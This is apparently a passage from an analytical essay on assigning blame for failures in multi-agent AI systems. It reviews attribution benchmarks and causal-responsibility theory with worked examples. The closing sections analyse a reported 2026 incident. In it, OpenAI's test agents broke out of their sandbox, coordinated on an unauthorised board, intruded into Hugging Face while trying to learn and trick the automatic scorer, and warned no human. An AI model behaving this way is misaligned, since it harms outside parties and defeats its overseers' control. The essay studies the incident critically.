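DeFA has the highest step accuracy overall, SOAP has the highest on Magentic-One's long runs, and CHIEF has the highest agent accuracy, at about 77 per cent. These rankings are tentative because the methods used different models and sometimes different runs. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran CHIEF with GPT-4o, it scored only 25.9 per cent on algorithm-built teams and 14.9 per cent on Magentic-One. They used half the runs and withheld the answers, and their version may have differed in other ways.

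Unlike CausalFlow, which runs a repaired program, none of the six methods carries out a correction in the failed run it diagnoses. DeFA uses a model to judge whether a correct action was possible at a step and whether the run would then have succeeded. These are the right questions for a but-for test, but the model's answers are predictions. A high score means that the predictions often match experts' labels, which are usually predictions too.

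### When experts defend different causes

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have more than one reasonable explanation. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs from 121 team configurations. Three experts independently examined every step of every run, marked any step that contributed to the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. They did not confer to reach a single answer.

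The experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the team to search the web first blames a different step from an analyst who would accept starting with code, because they compare the failure with different ideas of a successful run. MP-Bench keeps both views and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

In and colleagues also sampled several answers from each language model they tested. Together, these answers covered many of the experts' views, and the models' reasons were similar to the experts'. In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from its single labels, not from any inability of the models.

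That conclusion seems too strong. A benchmark that accepts several answers is easier, particularly for a model that can give several, and newer models also score much higher on the original labels. But clear labels seem to matter. On Who&When Pro, where researchers planted the errors, DeFA found the right step in 80.3 per cent of 300 text runs, and even the all-at-once judge found it in 69.7 per cent with the same model. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

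Experts who disagree about a failure may not all be right. One may have misread the log or proposed an action that would not have saved the run. MP-Bench records an ideal action for each marked step, so researchers could carry out these actions and see which ones save the run. If several do, the failure has several but-for causes, and choosing one depends on convention or purpose.

### Feature scores and checks on each run

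A developer may care more about what kind of mistake the agents keep making than about the exact step where one occurred. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to identify recurring kinds of mistakes: feature attribution, with tools such as SHAP, and checking each run's log.

The first experiment applied feature attribution to a single prediction, whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. Slight changes to the text left the ranking of important words fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.86 for a simple classifier and 0.61 for a neural network. The second experiment examined single agents on two sets of tasks, airline customer service and web research. GPT-5 read each log without being told the outcome and checked for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state.

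In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with this problem and 73.5 per cent of those without it. In the web tasks, the agent chose the wrong tool in 48 per cent of failed runs and in no successful ones.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared this with feature attribution by training a simple model to predict success in the airline tasks from the six checks, then applying SHAP to it. Departing from the user's intent ranked highest, followed by losing track of the state and using tools incorrectly. They conclude that SHAP can summarise which problems matter across many runs, but that diagnosing a single failure requires its log.

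This is reasonable, but the log checks don't identify causes either. A run can contain a problem and fail for another reason, and nobody corrected the problems to see whether the runs would then succeed. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones, perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more small mistakes. The study also has no labelled steps to check GPT-5's diagnoses against.

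The samples are very small. The airline percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although another table in the paper gives 22 failures and 28 successes. The web tasks had only two successes, so the absence of wrong tool choices among them means little.

### Mistakes that recur

The most common pattern in the examples is an early mistake that looks harmless until another agent relies on it. The wrong sales file, the wrong click and the overlooked film all led to later steps that were reasonable given what the agents had received. Judges often blame the last agent in such a chain. For example, Ma and colleagues describe an agent that reports "no results found" because an earlier agent made the search too narrow.

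Requirements also get lost between agents, as with the five-minute walk. Sometimes the original instruction is too vague. Ma and colleagues describe a repair that changed "search for Oscar-winning films" to "search for 2023 Oscar-winning films".

Teams can also get stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues blame the orchestrator if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors. They blame the agent carrying out the work if the orchestrator changes its approach but the results stay bad. Applying this rule requires reading the whole loop, because a single repetition looks much the same in both cases.

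## How the choice of step, action or agent changes the cause

A failure label usually names both an agent and a step. Each is a unit, meaning a kind of thing that an explanation can name as a cause, and the same run can look quite different depending on which unit an investigator scores.

Suppose that agent A makes errors at steps 1 and 2, and agent B makes one at step 3. The task fails if step 3 is wrong and at least one of steps 1 and 2 is wrong. Correcting one error doesn't affect the others.

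Correcting step 3 alone makes the run succeed, so step 3 has responsibility 1. Correcting only step 1 or only step 2 doesn't help, because the other is still wrong, so each has responsibility 1/2. For the Shapley values, the errors are added one at a time in each of the six possible orders, and a step's share is the fraction of orders in which adding its error makes the run fail. Step 3's error does this unless it comes first, which happens in two orders, so its share is 4/6. In those two orders, the second error makes the run fail. It comes from step 1 in one order and step 2 in the other, so each has a share of 1/6.

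Now treat each agent as one unit that either makes all its errors or works correctly. The task fails only if both agents go wrong, so the results change:

| Unit | Responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 (A) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| step 2 (A) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| step 3 (B) | 1 | 2/3 |
| agent A | 1 | 1/2 |
| agent B | 1 | 1/2 |

Merging A's steps raises its share from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing in the run has changed.

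Counting by step also has the perverse effect that an agent can reduce its share by repeating its mistake. Suppose A had made nine errors, any one of which was enough to ruin the task together with B's. B's error would then complete the failure unless it came first, which happens in one-tenth of the possible orders. B would get 9/10, and A would get 1/10 for all nine of its errors. With a single error, A would have got 1/2.

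Halpern's definition is more stable in this example. By step, the causes are step 3 alone and steps 1 and 2 together, which match agents B and A. But merging steps into agents can change its results too. Suppose all three steps are wrong, and the task fails if at least two are. By step, each pair of errors is a cause, and each error has a share of 1/3. By agent, only correcting A would prevent the failure, so A is the only cause and has the whole share. B is no longer part of any cause, like the smaller polluter in Halpern's river example.

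### Grounds for choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, because no set of variables is uniquely correct. For example, an engineer might attribute a serious traffic accident to the design of the road, an educator to the driver's poor training, a sociologist to the nearby pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up. All four answers are reasonable, and each requires different variables. They hold that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them.

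Halpern and Hitchcock think some choices are better than others. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes, for example, has to defend her model, and her opponent needs to know which objections are fair. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest several, which also apply to the choice of steps and agents.

One objection to a causal model is that two of its variables are logically related. Martha could not have said "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. For the same reason, a model can't have one variable for whether agent A made any errors and another for whether A's first step was wrong. It would have to allow an intervention in which A makes no errors and step 1 is still wrong, which is impossible. Investigators therefore have to score agents and their steps in separate models.

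Variables that cover too much time cause a different problem. In another of their examples, a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, his campfire will burn down the forest. With a single variable for "forest fire", the trip and the fire depend on each other, and the equations have no consistent solution. Separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June solve the problem.

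An agent that acts more than once can create the same loop. If A writes a draft, B criticises it and A revises it, a single variable for A's conduct would both influence B and depend on B. Halpern's definition doesn't cover models with such loops. Merging A's steps worked in the first example only because A didn't react to B. One can still treat the agent as a unit by making its policy the variable, since developers fix the policy before the run.

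The values each variable can take also matter. Suppose soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, and a sergeant and a major both order them to march. If each officer's variable has only the values "march" and "no order", the model can't represent a conflict, so it needs a third value for a different order. Similarly, the agent-level model of the failed run leaves out the possibility that A makes just one error. Under the rule that two errors ruin the task, adding this value raises B's degree of responsibility from 0 to 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on B if A had made one error.

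Halpern and Hitchcock consider what happens as someone keeps adding variables to a model. If the verdict keeps changing, a lawyer can object to the point at which an opponent stops adding them. If the verdict settles, that is a strong reason to accept the model at that point. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire changes nothing important. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle does change whether Billy's throw counts as a cause, because it creates a new path from Suzy's throw to the bottle, through Billy's rock not hitting. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that only changes of this kind affect the verdict, but they leave a full mathematical account to later work.

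In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and that the story being modeled doesn't determine which variables to use. In *Causes and Explanations*, he and Pearl concede that the sensitivity of causal claims to a model's level of detail might look like a defect. They prefer to see it as a sign that our judgments about causes depend on the inner structure of a process, which a model should therefore represent.

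### When a coarser model is faithful to a finer one

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, study when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. They use a function, τ, that translates every state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. Roughly, the simple model is faithful if two routes always lead to the same result:

τ(result of an intervention in the detailed model) = result of the corresponding intervention in the simple model

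In the failed run, let τ set A to wrong if step 1 or step 2 is wrong, and B to wrong if step 3 is wrong. Correcting steps 1 and 2 in the detailed model corresponds to correcting A in the simple one, and the task succeeds in both models. Correcting step 1 alone has no counterpart in the simple model, because its effect on A depends on step 2, which the simple model doesn't represent separately.

Other groupings fail this test. Suppose we keep step 1 separate and merge steps 2 and 3 into a "second half", which counts as wrong if either step is. Now compare two possible runs:

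| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Second half | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong | succeeds |
| wrong | right | wrong | wrong | fails |

The simple model can't distinguish these runs, so no equation for the outcome can be correct for both. An investigator should not use this grouping to assign responsibility.

Beckers and Halpern define several kinds of abstraction and call constructive abstraction the cleanest. It sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, one for each variable in the simple model, as with A's two steps. Strong abstraction is a weaker kind that doesn't require such clusters, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive.

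These definitions also specify which interventions have to match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes an older notion, exact transformation, as arguably too flexible. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows by example that if the analyst allows only a few interventions, a simple model can omit a real causal link and still qualify. An agent-level summary that matches the log of one run may therefore be wrong about what a correction would do.

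Faithfulness rules out bad groupings, but it doesn't settle the choice between steps and agents. A's share differs between the two models of the failed run, even though both models are correct. Beckers and Halpern leave open whether one could define actual causation across several models instead of within one. They see a practical need for simpler models in explainable AI, because the only available model is often too complicated for people to understand.

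### Changing a unit by itself

Every causal judgment depends on an intervention, so it makes sense to choose units that someone could change without changing the others. Suppose that agents A and B are the same language model with different instructions. A developer can rewrite A's instructions and leave B alone, so A and B are reasonable units. But retraining the model would change both. For someone who can only retrain the model, the model is the unit, and it has a responsibility of 1 and the whole Shapley share.

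Steps may not be separable either. If A's second error merely repeats its first, correcting step 1 also corrects step 2 and saves the run, so the responsibility of step 1 rises from 1/2 to 1. Correcting step 2 alone still doesn't save the run, and under Halpern's 2015 definition step 2 is no longer part of a cause. An investigator who assumes that the two errors are independent will understate the responsibility of step 1 and wrongly count step 2 as part of a cause.

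The best unit also depends on what the person asking can change. A developer who can add checks to individual steps can see from the step-level scores that one check at step 3 would have prevented the failure, whereas repairing A's work would have taken two. A customer who buys complete agents from different suppliers can't add those checks, but she can see from the agent-level scores that replacing either agent with a reliable one would have prevented the failure.

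This is a good reason to choose a unit, but not to assign blame. Step 3 may be the easiest place to add a check even if B's error was understandable and A's errors were careless. A regulator concerned with carelessness would have to examine what each agent knew, which neither set of scores measures.

### Which parts of a system are agents

Describing a component as an agent is a modelling choice too. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) contrasts two ways to draw the same system. An ordinary causal graph treats everything as a mechanism, while a causal influence diagram marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which stand for what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

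In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for when the second description is justified. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. They use this definition to derive an algorithm for finding agents in empirical data. They point out that people who model AI systems often just assume where the agents are, and that wrong assumptions can lead to mistakes about safety.

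A simple thermostat switches on a heater when the temperature falls below 18 degrees. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on and make the room even colder. Under the test, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the engineer who designed it is, because she would have chosen a different rule if she had known about the cooler.

In the failed run, B might be a fixed script with a bug. B's error would still be a cause with responsibility 1, because a cause doesn't have to be an agent. But anyone who wants to know which agents contributed should replace B with the developer who wrote the script. This could also change the number of units. If the same developer wrote A's instructions and those instructions produced A's errors, all three errors lead back to her.

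### Fixing the units first or starting from the question

The strongest reason to fix the units in advance is that people who choose them afterwards can pick the ones that give the verdict they want. In the first example, A's supplier would prefer to count steps, which gives A a third of the responsibility, and B's supplier would prefer to count agents. Both can defend their models as faithful. Fixed units also let researchers compare results across runs, which benchmarks such as Who&When depend on. However, a supplier who knows that the score counts steps can still cheat by changing how its agent divides up its work.

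However, a list fixed in advance may leave out the cause. In Sharma's simulated payments, a method that could change only the agent's actions never found a lost message. With a fixed list, the engineer and the sociologist must also give the same answer about the traffic accident, although only the engineer can rebuild the road. Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for.

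The two positions can be reconciled by letting the question determine the units, as long as the investigator states the question before calculating any scores. The investigator can then check whether the verdict holds at the next finer or coarser level, much as Halpern and Hitchcock suggest for added variables. In the first example, the investigator can safely say that A and B both contributed and that correcting step 3 would have been enough, but needs a reason to count steps before saying that B bears two thirds of the responsibility.

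### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of AI agents when some of them broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI to study the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these took part in the intrusion.

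How responsible was each of the 700? Suppose for simplicity that they were interchangeable and that any m of them would have been enough. One agent's participation becomes decisive once 700 − m others have withdrawn, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(700 − m + 1), or 1/(701 − m):

| Participants needed (m) | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 |
| 350 | 1/351 |
| 690 | 1/11 |
| 700 | 1 |

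The true value of m is unknown, but the group treated as one unit has responsibility 1 whatever m is, because the intrusion would not have happened if none of the agents had taken part. An investigator who looks only at individual agents might conclude that each one hardly mattered, and would miss that the intrusion depended on the group.

The figure of 700 is also uncertain, because it comes from a language model that METR used to classify the agents' records and includes agents that only helped to prepare the intrusion. The agents were not interchangeable either. The share of active agents that had joined in rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed a way in. That agent may have been much more important than the formula implies, unless another would soon have made the same discovery. METR found some evidence of such backups. When one agent started the main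 message board, others had already been using a different board for about five hours.

A small number of agents coordinated the others, and METR identified 11 as the most important coordinators of the intrusion. All 11 had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so the records don't show whether activity would have fallen as sharply if only the coordinators had stopped.

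The result changes again if the unit is an omission. METR found that no agent alerted a human and that only three to six considered it. If a single warning would have led OpenAI to stop the intrusion, then each agent's silence passes the but-for test, and each agent has responsibility 1 for not reporting, even though its responsibility for what it did could be only 1/700.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a patient stays ill because none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats him. Any of them could have, but only one was assigned to him. They use a ranking of what is normal to single out that doctor's omission as the cause. As far as METR's account shows, nobody had assigned any of OpenAI's agents to report the others, so the ranking would have to come from something else, such as a general rule that agents should report a break-in. A warning also seems unlikely to have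 worked, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of such behaviour and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's accounts focus on larger units. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model. METR estimates that this model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. For a developer, the model is a sensible unit because retraining it would change hundreds of agents at once. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI also described the breach as a systemic failure of alignment and security, which makes the company's practices the unit. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) states in a section heading that OpenAI's product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so,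 leaving them out of the tests may also have been a cause, provided someone would have acted on the alarm in time.

The test itself is another possible cause. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. A test designer can act on this cause without retraining any model.

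### What the agents were after

METR found in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of them already believed that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no genuine solution to steal. In the first weeks after the incident, the usual explanation had been that the agents wanted the answers to their test, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for them.

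The main evidence comes from the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A language model read their written reasoning and labelled each agent with one or more motives. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 agents mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. When the model was limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The earlier explanation therefore had some support but was incomplete.

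METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says that the two leading motives were often hard to separate. GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling, and it had also run some of the agents in the intrusion. METR noticed that its labels often reflected the point of view of the agent whose record it was labelling. The sample also leaves out the agents that joined earlier and found the way in, and their motives may have been different.

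Even accurate labels would show only what the agents wrote, and the blackmail experiments showed that a motive can appear in a model's reasoning without affecting what the model does. METR reports no re-run that tested its conclusion. It couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but re-running it would have covered only about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

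The records suggest a good experiment, which is to tell the agents how their answers were really scored. The agents had worked out the expected answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not included that check, and according to METR, the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers. If curiosity about the scorer caused the intrusion, knowing this should have made them much less likely to join it.

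Researchers could test this on one agent by restarting it just before it joined, with the same messages on the board and one added sentence about the scoring. Repeating this many times would show how often such an agent still takes part. It would not show whether the intrusion would still have happened, because the other agents would have read and responded to this one's posts. To find that out, researchers would have to re-run the whole group.
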